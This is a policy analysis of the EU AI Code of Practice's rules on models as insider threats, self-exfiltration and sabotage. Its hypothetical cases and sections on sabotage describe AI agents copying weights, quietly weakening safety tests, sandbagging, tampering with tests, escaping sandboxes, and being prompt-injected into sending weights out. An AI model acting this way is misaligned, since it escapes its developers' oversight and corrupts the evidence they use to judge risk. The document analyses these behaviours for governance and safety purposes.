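# Guarding frontier AI models against self-exfiltration and sabotage: the EU Code of Practice and AI control measures

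## The EU rules for the most capable AI models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Only the Safety and Security chapter, called the Code from here on, deals specifically with the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models, including the risk that people lose control of one. They also agree to protect the models against "insider threats", which in the Code include AI models as well as disloyal employees. A model might move its own weights out of secure storage (self-exfiltration) or covertly damage work its developer gives it (sabotage). Control measures are safeguards meant to limit the harm even if a model does not share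 its developer's aims.

### Models, weights, agents and misalignment

An AI model gets its behaviour from training, not from hand-written instructions. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful text, images or other output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

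A general-purpose model, such as the kind that runs a chatbot, can do many different kinds of task competently and be built into many products. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are exceptions and don't qualify, however much computation went into them.

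An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's code, to work through a task in many steps with little human help. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers agents mostly through the properties that make a model an agent. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the ability to operate autonomously, the ability to use tools, and access to computing power or physical systems.

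The same list includes misalignment, which is a mismatch between what a model tends to do and what people want from it. The Code names two forms, misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second. Neither implies that the model is conscious or malicious. For example, a model trained to write software that passes its tests might learn to tamper with the tests, which would make it misaligned with its developer's intent. The Code classes misalignment as a "propensity", or tendency, and treats propensities separately from capabilities. A provider therefore has to assess both what its model can do and what it tends to do, and a reassuring result on one does not rule out a problem with the other.

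### Article 55 and the models it covers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. These include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models "with systemic risk". The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

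The text of Article 55(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, contains four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
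- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties to mitigate risk and to secure the model are broad enough to cover a model that works against its own developer, although this wording does not mention that case. The Commission also reads the law that way. Its guidelines treat the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as a serious incident that a provider must report.

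A model can come under Article 55 in two ways. The usual way is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the field advances. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

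A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid classification by citing mitigations it has built or plans to build, since the model still poses risks that need continued assessment. Good safeguards, including control measures, count towards compliance with Article 55 but do not take a model out of its scope.

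Providers that publish a model's weights under an open-source licence still have these duties. The duties apply before release, because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that builds its general abilities. The Commission also treats every later version from the same provider as part of the same model.

### The status of the Code, and who has signed it

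Article 55 leaves open how a provider should do any of this, including what counts as an adequate evaluation or adequate security. The Code supplies detailed answers. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, civil society and others. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the chapter. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the full code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

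A signatory could in principle follow an "adequate" code and still fall short of Article 55. The Code's statement of objectives includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025 that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity", but the Commission's guidelines contradict this. Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards carry that presumption. These are the formal European technical standards that are eventually to take over the Code's role.

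Signing the Code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission focuses on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, and warns that the provider may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Even companies that reject the Code are therefore likely to be judged against it.

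In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories held 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the others are smaller firms, and a company may sign without having a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures overstates how many companies the chapter binds in practice. Meta, the most prominent absentee, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list either. In the summer of 2026 Meta did accept a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti*, but that code does not address systemic risk.

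The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and it promised in its *General FAQ* that the AI Office would regard signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement two days before enforcement began and included "loss of human control" among the risks that providers of the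 most advanced models must address.

### The ten commitments

The Code consists of ten commitments, which Samwald and colleagues break down into more specific measures. Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and keeps it up to date. Under Commitments 2, 3 and 4, the signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each of them, and determines whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse certain requests, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. Under Commitment 7, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision to go ahead with a particular model. Commitment 8 requires it to assign responsibility for systemic risk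 within the company and to provide enough staff, money and computing power to manage that risk. Commitment 9 covers the reporting of serious incidents, and Commitment 10 covers record-keeping and the publication of summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce risk. CSET criticised this condition on publication because it leaves the public with little to examine. The AI Office, however, receives the Framework unredacted, and the Model Report too unless national security law requires cuts.

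### The risk cycle

Commitments 2 to 6 set out a process that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market, and repeat in full when it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. Between these full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as after a set amount of further training.

A provider whose new model can work on software for a day without supervision would identify the risks by listing what could go wrong on a large scale and writing scenarios for each entry. In one scenario, the model might use its access to the company's systems for something nobody authorised. The provider would then analyse the risk by gathering outside evidence such as research papers and incident records, testing what the model can do and tends to do, modelling how the scenario might unfold, and estimating how probable and how severe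 the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a verbal grade such as "moderate".

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its results with the risk tiers in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The provider adds a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests failed to bring out, improvements after the assessment, and the chance that mitigations are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add mitigations, restrict or withhold the model where necessary, and start again from risk identification. This requirement applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, and "use" in the Code includes the signatory's own use.

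The weak point is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A signatory may revise its Framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could therefore loosen its criteria as a launch approaches, although the regulator would see the change. CSET goes too far in saying that fixing the criteria beforehand prevents this.

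### Four risks that every signatory must assess

A provider that signs the Code draws up most of its list of risks itself, but must include four that the Code calls specified systemic risks. It must define risk tiers for these four, but may use another kind of criterion for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials |
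| Loss of control | People no longer able to direct, change or stop a model reliably |
| Cyber offence | Help with sophisticated, large-scale cyber-attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Three of the four risks typically come from a person using a model to do harm, but loss of control can come from the model's own behaviour. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By this definition, people would have lost control of a model that obeyed shutdown commands only most of the time, even if no disaster followed.

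The Code's list of possible sources of loss-of-control risk includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having one's goals changed, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. This complicates the whole cycle, because providers rely on such tests to judge what is acceptable. The definition of loss of control mentions neither self-exfiltration nor sabotage, but both appear in the Code's provisions on securing and testing models.

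## What the Code means by self-exfiltration and sabotage

Self-exfiltration and sabotage appear together in Appendix 4.4 of the Code, which deals with insider threats. Signatories commit to protecting against such threats, "including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". The Code's glossary defines exfiltration and insider threats but not sabotage, so providers have to work out what sabotage means from the surrounding text.

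### Self-exfiltration

Samwald and colleagues define "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets". The definition applies to material held in secure storage, and the party responsible may be "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". It is wider than the usual meaning of exfiltration in computer security, which is moving data out of a protected system. Under the glossary, a model that gets into the store where the company keeps its weights and reads them has exfiltrated them, even if no copy leaves the company's systems. The drafters may have included access because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it.

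Taking "associated assets" instead of the weights also counts as exfiltration, although the glossary does not define the term. An earlier version of the text, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives "unreleased algorithmic insights" as an example, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build or train better models. The final Code keeps the term "associated assets" but drops the example. Its detailed rules on storage and access, in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, protect only "unreleased model parameters". A model that took a secret training method would therefore meet the definition of exfiltration, even though those two appendices do not protect such methods.

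The brackets around "self-" let the term cover both a criminal group stealing a model's weights (exfiltration) and a model moving its own weights (self-exfiltration). The words "and/or" cover a mixture of the two, such as a hacker who manipulates a model into sending its weights out. A model that takes another model's weights is not "the model itself", but it can be "an unauthorised actor", because the glossary does not limit actors to human beings.

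The Code is less clear on whether access with permission counts as self-exfiltration. The word "unauthorised" applies only to the other actor, so on a literal reading any access by a model to its own weights counts, even when an engineer has told it to load them. Companies use models to help train and test other models, and some of that routine work would then count as a security breach. Commitment 6, on security mitigations, supports a more sensible reading because it covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", which suggests that a model, too, exfiltrates only when it acts without permission.

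"Secure storage" also needs interpretation. Running a model requires loading its weights into memory, and a thief might take them from there without accessing the disk. Appendix 4.2 calls for protecting the weights during transport, temporary storage and use as well as at rest, so a definition limited to the disk would exclude situations that the Code itself covers.

The glossary requires no motive for exfiltration, but the access or transfer must actually happen. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum on US national security policy, defines self-exfiltration as a model's "attempt to exfiltrate its weights". Under the Code, an attempt that fails completely is at most a "near miss", the glossary's term for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Access alone meets the glossary's definition, however, so a model that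 reads its weights and then fails to get them out has gone beyond a near miss, which narrows the difference between the two definitions.

### Insider threats and the word "hostile"

The glossary describes insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to an organisation's sensitive resources. It also includes "accidental model leakage". Its examples are senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and model self-exfiltration.

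Other definitions leave out AI models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most US government frameworks on insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel, which they consider a gap in coverage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a reporting guide meant to suit both the Code and two US state laws. It uses "insider threats" only for employees and contractors, and covers models under "autonomous AI misbehavior". A provider following the guide would report the same self-exfiltration risk under a different heading from the Code's.

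The definition also covers less capable models. The Code uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk and "AI model" to mean any AI model. A small, old model that a company uses to review software changes can therefore be an insider threat if it has access to something sensitive.

Access separates insiders from outsiders. The glossary's entry for "non-state external threats" describes attackers with no existing access to the organisation and indicates their strength as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It gives no similar measure for insiders, so each provider has to judge how capable a hostile model it should plan for.

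The Code does not define "hostile". Applied to a person, the word suggests ill will, such as a grudge against the employer or loyalty to a foreign government. If it meant the same for a model, a provider would have to establish whether the model has anything like ill will, and there is no accepted way to do that. The word could also describe any unauthorised operation that works against the organisation, whatever its cause.

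The text favours the plainer sense. It lists self-exfiltration among its examples of hostile operations without adding a condition about motive. The Code's other terms for bad behaviour by models also focus on conduct. It defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", and lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The definition of lawlessness resembles the law of negligence, in which a court asks what a reasonable person would have done and need not establish what the defendant was thinking.

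"Hostile" must still exclude accidents, since the glossary would otherwise have no reason to list accidental leakage separately. The most likely test is whether the model's actions were directed towards the forbidden result. A model meets this test if it tries several routes to the weight store and deletes the record of each attempt, but not if it saves a file in the wrong folder. The company can often tell the difference from its logs without settling anything about the model's inner life.

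American definitions avoid much of this difficulty because they cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", a phrase that Pistillo and colleagues quote from the US National Insider Threat Task Force. They therefore include careless employees as well as spies. The Code is narrower and covers only one kind of accident, the leak of a model.

For most purposes, nobody has to prove a model's intent. The duty to protect against insider threats applies before the model has done anything whose motive could be questioned. The duty to report a serious incident depends on whether the model was directly or indirectly involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough. The Code's introductory recitals add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hostility might matter later if the AI Office and a provider disagreed about whether the provider should have guarded against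 a particular event, but both would still have to argue from what the model did.

### Two readings of sabotage

The word "sabotage" occurs twice in the Code, both times in Appendix 4.4. One is in the general promise to protect against insider threats. The other is in point (4), which aims to reduce "the risk of sabotage to model training and use" and lists only one way to do so, "checking training data for indications of tampering".

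Sabotage can be read narrowly to mean tampering with training data. For example, a model writing training material for its successor might slip in passages that teach the successor to resist correction. A wider reading covers any covert damage a model does to work entrusted to it, including training data, training code, safety tests, and the systems people use to oversee models.

The single listed means is the most obvious support for the narrow reading. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reduces point (4) to checking training data in its summary of the Code. Measure 6.2 also supports this reading, because it requires a signatory that departs from a listed means to find another that achieves the same objective. This implies that using the listed means is enough to comply.

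The drafting history also fits the narrow reading. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the measure on insider threats listed only background checks and staff training, and did not mention models. When the drafters later added sabotage, they attached one safeguard to it and placed it under a commitment about cybersecurity, which does not obviously cover a badly written safety test. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, separately mentions defences against a model's ability to "subvert its other safety mitigations", so the Code would still address some of the wider problem under the narrow reading. A company might also fairly argue that the obligations it signs up to should be clear.

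The wide reading starts from the objective in point (4), which is broader than the means. Checks on training data cannot prevent sabotage of a model's use, so "sabotage" must cover more than tampering with data. A signatory's own use of a model counts too, and Measure 7.1, on what a Model Report must describe, refers to a model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Writing a safety test for another model is therefore a use that a model could sabotage. Appendix 4.4 could also have repeated the narrower phrase that Measure 3.1 uses for training data, "data poisoning or tampering".

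The argument from cybersecurity would exclude behaviour that the Code covers. Commitment 6 is about unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. A model that poisons data it had permission to write has done none of these, but Appendix 4.4 plainly covers what it did.

Researchers mostly use "sabotage" in the wide sense. Anthropic has tested models for several kinds of sabotage, including steering people towards bad decisions and inserting subtle bugs into code. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has looked for attempts to "sabotage safety research". Delaney and colleagues count interference with safety research, training data, evaluations and training code as sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues define it more widely still, as an attempt to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with a task, research, or system".

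The Code also contains a rule for doubtful cases. In one of the recitals, signatories recognise that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation" is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Purposive interpretation means reading a provision according to its purpose. Appendix 4.4 is meant to keep a model with inside access from undermining the safety of the models a company builds. That purpose covers both weakened safety tests, which can hide a dangerous ability in the next model, and poisoned data, which can create one.

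The Code's definition of "including" weakens the best argument for the narrow reading. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate security mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary defines the word as introducing a non-exhaustive minimum. The data check is therefore the minimum a provider must do about sabotage, and the measure may require more.

The wide reading of the word is better supported. The narrow one may still matter in practice, because a provider that only checks its training data can cite the only safeguard the text lists. EU lawyers often resolve an ambiguous word by comparing a law's official language versions, but they cannot do so here because the Code's official publication is in English only, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

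The AI Office is better placed to settle the point, because signatories accept under the same recital that they must interpret the Code in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act. The chairs of the drafting groups also asked the office to keep providing guidance as the technology develops. The European Commission says the signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

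### Related behaviour that the terms do not cover

Misuse by a customer is usually neither self-exfiltration nor sabotage. When a user persuades a model to help write malicious software, the model does what the user asked and the software harms other people. The Code covers such misuse mainly under risks such as cyber offence. The distinction is less clear inside the company. An employee who orders an agent to corrupt training data is an insider threat using the agent as a tool, but the damage to the data is the same as if the agent had acted alone.

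Developers often run models in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes as a safeguard against self-exfiltration. A model that escapes from a sandbox has defeated that safeguard, but it has not self-exfiltrated unless it also takes its weights or associated assets.

The Code lists self-replication, in which a model sets up further running copies of itself, separately from exfiltration. The two often occur together, because a model generally needs its weights on someone else's computers to run there. But either can happen alone. A model might use the ordinary launch system to start extra copies of itself on the company's own servers, without any weights leaving their protected environment. It might also move its weights to an outside server where nobody ever runs them, which would be exfiltration without replication. Once a model's weights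 are public, there is no secure storage left to take them from, and Commitment 6 stops applying.

Cheating on a task is closer to sabotage. A model that alters a test so that its own faulty program passes does so to get a good score, and the damage is a by-product. Under the wide reading, whether this counts as sabotage depends largely on what the model damaged and whether it hid the damage. "Cheating" is an adequate description if the test was a throwaway exercise, but if the company relies on the test to decide whether a new model is safe, the result is hard to distinguish from sabotage. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report such incidents as evidence about a model's motives, which seems right even when nobody would call the incident sabotage.

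Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) counts as deception under the Code, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of it when they test a model. Anthropic classes it as sabotage. Both labels can be correct, since a model that hides an ability during a safety test deceives the testers and spoils the test. A model that openly refuses a task does neither, because the developer knows the task was not done.

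Honest mistakes are neither hostile operations in the Code's sense nor sabotage in the ordinary sense. Delaney and colleagues likewise exclude failures that occur because a task was beyond the model's abilities. The Code lists such failures separately among its sources of risk, as "lack of performance reliability". Oddly, this means that an accidental leak of a model is an insider threat, but an accidental bug that makes a safety test useless is not, even if the bug does more harm.

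### Five invented cases

Suppose an agent has to restart a crashed training run that is producing the next version of its own model. To do this, it copies a checkpoint, a set of weights saved partway through training, from the protected store to an ordinary company disk. If its instructions allowed this, the sensible reading is that nothing has gone wrong. If they did not, the agent has transferred weights from secure storage without permission. This is self-exfiltration even though the agent was only trying to do its work, but it is much less clearly a hostile operation. Read literally, the Code would have the company report the misplaced copy as a serious cybersecurity breach, which is in tension with the recital that reporting should be proportionate to the risk.

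Suppose a company asks an agent to write a test of whether its next model can carry out cyber-attacks. The agent quietly leaves out the kinds of question that the new model would answer best, and describes the test as complete. This is not exfiltration, because no weights have moved. It is sabotage on the wide reading, because the agent has covertly damaged work that people rely on to oversee a model, but not on the narrow reading, because the training data is intact. The Code's definition of deception would still fit. If the agent had left the questions out because it did not know they mattered, the test would be just as weak, but the cause would be honest error.

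Suppose an agent finds a flaw in its sandbox during a test, connects to the internet and opens an account with a cloud computing company. This escape is relevant to loss of control, but it is not self-exfiltration because the agent's weights have not moved. The developer might record it as a near miss, or report it as a serious incident if the agent attacked other systems on the way. If the agent also uploads the developer's unpublished training methods to the new account, it has taken what are probably "associated assets". Taking those from secure storage is exfiltration, even if the weights stay in place.

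A company might use a small AI model, well below the threshold for systemic risk, to review software changes before they take effect. Criminals could hide an instruction in a file the model reads, causing it to send them the weights of the company's flagship model. This would be exfiltration but not self-exfiltration, because the weights belong to another model. The criminals are outside attackers, but the reviewing model has inside access, so the event may also count as an insider threat. That depends on whether "hostile" describes the whole operation or only the people who planned it. The purpose of the rule supports the broader reading, because the inside access made the theft possible and the weights are gone under either reading.

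If a shop uses a commercial coding agent to maintain its accounting software and the agent covertly plants a fault in it, that is sabotage in the ordinary sense, and "use" in the Code includes use by customers. Appendix 4.4 probably still does not apply, because it protects a provider against insiders with access to sensitive resources and is part of a set of rules about systemic risk. One shop's accounts are not the provider's resources, and damage to them is not a large-scale harm. The case would be different if the agent planted the same fault in the software of thousands of businesses, or if there were evidence that it does similar things to its developer's own code.

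## Why the Code treats a model as a possible insider threat

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that its drafters added models to the measure on insider threats "so as to account for rogue internal deployment threat models". A threat model describes how an attack could unfold. A rogue internal deployment usually means a copy of a model that runs on its developer's own computers without permission or without the normal safeguards.

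That sentence identifies a danger but does not argue that it is likely or serious. Anyone who wants the full argument has to piece it together from the drafts and the final text. It has four premises:

1. A model at work inside a company already has access that an outside attacker would have to win.
2. A model running outside the company escapes the safeguards that depend on the company running it.
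3. Where models write code, run evaluations and watch other models, sabotage can corrupt the evidence about every other risk.
4. Waiting for proof is too risky.

The Code contains the fourth premise as a general principle and nearly states the first. The second and third are reconstructions based mostly on material in the drafts.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). It covered safety and security mitigations in a single measure. Its list of systemic risks was explicitly non-exhaustive and open to change as science advanced. The drafters received 354 responses, and some respondents asked for more concrete mitigations.

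In December 2024 the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* split the measure in two and set the security level at SL3, on a five-step scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Providers were to withstand "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", but the listed safeguards against insiders covered only employees and contractors. The draft also included models that deceive people or evade oversight among its systemic risks, under the heading "loss of human oversight", but the drafters had not yet connected this risk to the rules on insiders.

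In the Code's third draft, from March 2025, the security commitment covered "insider threats from humans or AI systems", and its measure on insiders covered self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. The drafters added sandboxes to the examples of safeguards and kept SL3 as the minimum security level. They also restored the first draft's label, "loss of control", because respondents had found it clearer.

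Respondents do not seem to have prompted the chairs to add models as possible insider threats. In their summary of changes to the security commitment, the chairs said feedback led them to make the measures less prescriptive and to let providers protect the riskiest models first, but they mentioned no feedback when they explained the addition of models. Some of the 336 responses to the second draft may still have raised the point.

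The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, added a definition of insider threats and the check on training data as a safeguard against sabotage. The third draft had listed safeguards only as "illustrative examples", but the final Code requires the listed ones unless a signatory finds an equivalent. It also dropped SL3. Each signatory now sets its own "Security Goal", which must take insiders into account but need not meet any outside benchmark for how capable an insider the safeguards must stop.

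### Access from the inside

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to break into the company's network, obtain the right permissions, find the weights and avoid detection. A coding agent that maintains the company's training software already has an account, and its instructions may describe the systems around it. Its ordinary work, such as running programs and moving large files, can look much like theft.

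The Code's glossary comes close to stating this premise when it distinguishes insiders from outside attackers by their access. The third draft also suggested reassessing a model before granting it "network, internet, or hardware access", which implies that the drafters thought each new permission could increase risk.

A security engineer might object that ordinary cybersecurity already covers these risks, and that giving an agent too much access is a familiar mistake with a known remedy. Encryption, access controls and activity logs work the same way whether a person or a program is trying to open a file. A company can also control a model more tightly than it can control its staff. It can record everything the model does, remove its permissions in minutes and shut it down without notice.

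Much of this is right, and the Code's general security rules protect weights against models as well as people. But several of the standard measures against insiders, such as background checks, assume the insider is human. One rule limits "the number of people" with the most direct access to the weights, and a company could comply while giving the same access to hundreds of agents, although another rule requires explicit authorisation for software. The only test the Code lists for insider safeguards is "periodic personnel integrity testing". A company could do all of this well without examining what its agents could do with their permissions.

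Models also differ from employees because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a harmful tendency in one copy is probably present in the others. One engineer's disloyalty, by contrast, is weak evidence that the rest of the staff are disloyal. The objection is right that the techniques are mostly old, but it does not follow that companies would apply them to models without being told to.

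The premise matters most for a company's newest models, which may do sensitive work before release or without ever being released. But Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that models used only for internal research are outside the Code's scope, which he called "a crucial gap for loss-of-control scenarios". The third draft included a request that companies consider notifying the AI Office when they put such a model to significant internal use, but the final text omits this.

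The insider rules narrow this gap a little. Any AI model can be an insider threat, whether or not it is on the market, so a signatory must protect the models the Code covers from internal models outside its scope. Those internal models still need no risk assessment or Model Report.

### Safeguards that depend on the company

A provider can monitor its model, block harmful requests, withdraw the model from the market and switch it off, because the model runs on computers that the provider controls. None of these measures works on a copy running outside the provider's control. The Code does not make this argument explicitly, but it lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, and an escaped model can be compared with them.

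| Characteristic in the Code | How well it fits a model running outside the company |
|---|---|
| The risk grows with capability | Well. A more capable model is more likely to get out and can do more afterwards |
| The risk grows with the model's reach | Poorly. A single copy with no customers could be dangerous |
| The risk can outpace mitigations | Fairly well. The transfer could finish before anyone reacts, although large files take time to move |
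| The risk can trigger other risks | Well. A copy without safeguards could contribute to cyber-attacks, for example |
| The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse | Very well. Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
| A few actors or events can cause it | Well. One breach is enough |

The most important concern is that self-exfiltration can be irreversible. The Code's third draft defined secure deletion as removing the weights from every device that stores them, so that nobody can retrieve or reconstruct them, and a company cannot do that if the model has copied its weights to devices the company does not know about.

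A risk with any of the six characteristics is systemic only if it also has the Code's three essential ones: it must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A stolen copy that sits unused on a server would not pose such a risk. The premise therefore also assumes that somebody, or the model itself, can find enough computing power to run the copy. That is an obstacle for a very large model, which needs expensive hardware that its owner could disconnect.

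A harder objection is that the Code lets providers publish a model's weights, after which anyone can run the model without monitoring and nobody can recall it. If the Code allows this when a company chooses it, losing monitoring and recall cannot be intolerable in itself.

Before openly releasing a model, the company must find the risks of doing so acceptable, with safety mitigations that suit the way it plans to distribute the model. A model that is acceptable behind filters and monitoring may be unacceptable without them. Self-exfiltration would remove those protections from a model that the company had assessed only with them in place.

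The exemption in Commitment 6 follows the same logic. A provider need not apply the security mitigations to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because the weaker model's escape would add little to what is already available. The second premise is therefore strong for a model well ahead of the best open ones and weakens as open models catch up.

### Sabotage and the evidence about risk

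The third premise concerns a model that does not exfiltrate itself but covertly sabotages its work on other models, such as running safety tests, grading the results or monitoring. It could make a dangerous successor look safe. The drafters knew that models are used for this work, because a Model Report must describe such uses.

The drafters came closest to this argument in the third draft, which gave an example of how a company might define an unacceptable level of loss-of-control risk. The example described a model that poisons the training data of future models and plants backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, in the software that runs them. The suggested mitigations included monitoring, AI control, further training and security measures. The chairs cautioned that the example illustrated a format and that they did not necessarily endorse its content.

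Another part of the third draft asked companies to report which systemic risks could arise while a model was still in development. It gave three examples of when such risks might be significant:

- the company's security does not match the risks it forecasts for the model;
- the model can substantially undermine safety mitigations, or is autonomous enough to carry out an exfiltration;
- AI does a substantial part of the research, for example by making researchers five times as productive.

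In the final Code, Measure 1.3 (on reviewing the Framework) replaces most of these assessments and omits the list. Providers in particular had complained that the assessments created too much paperwork for too little reduction in risk.

Sabotage could also undermine judgements about all the other risks. This point appears in neither the draft nor the final text, but it follows from how the Code works, because evaluation results feed into every later step of the risk cycle. An agent that weakened the software for running tests could distort the findings on biological weapons and cyber-attacks as well as those on loss of control.

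The error could also pass from one model to the next. Under Appendix 2, a company may treat a model that has completed the full process as a "safe reference model". The company can then skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, for a later model that is similar and no more capable. If sabotage had corrupted the reference model's tests, the company would be relying on those flawed results for the later model too. The Code withdraws the status when there are reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but someone must first discover those grounds.

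One objection is that no company relies on a single test, so a sabotaged result should stand out against the others. The Code requires reproducible results, outside evaluators for most new models, and monitoring after release. Human researchers also make mistakes and occasionally commit fraud, and science still works because other people check the results.

Using several checks works only if they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss a given problem one time in ten. If they are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they all depend on the same compromised grading model, they may all miss it as often as one time in ten. A company that uses one model to write a test, run it and grade the answers has less redundancy than the number of its checks suggests. Outside evaluators help, but they test the finished model and may never see the data or software that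 produced it.

Even so, the word "every" in the premise is too strong, because studies of how much a model helps human volunteers, reports from users, and records of past incidents can all provide evidence that the model under suspicion never handled. It is more accurate to say that sabotage can do more damage when more of the evidence passes through a company's own models. One easy precaution is therefore to keep some of the evidence from passing through them.

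### Acting before there is proof

The first three premises describe what could happen. The third draft's explanation for adding models also refers to threat models and cites no incident. A critic could fairly say that the Code bases duties on a hypothetical scenario, and that "it might happen and would be terrible" can justify almost any rule.

The Code addresses uncertainty in general through a recital on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific proof is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. Signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly for systemic risks where the available data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". In the second and third drafts, the recital cited Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes the principle a basis of environmental policy. The final text omits this citation.

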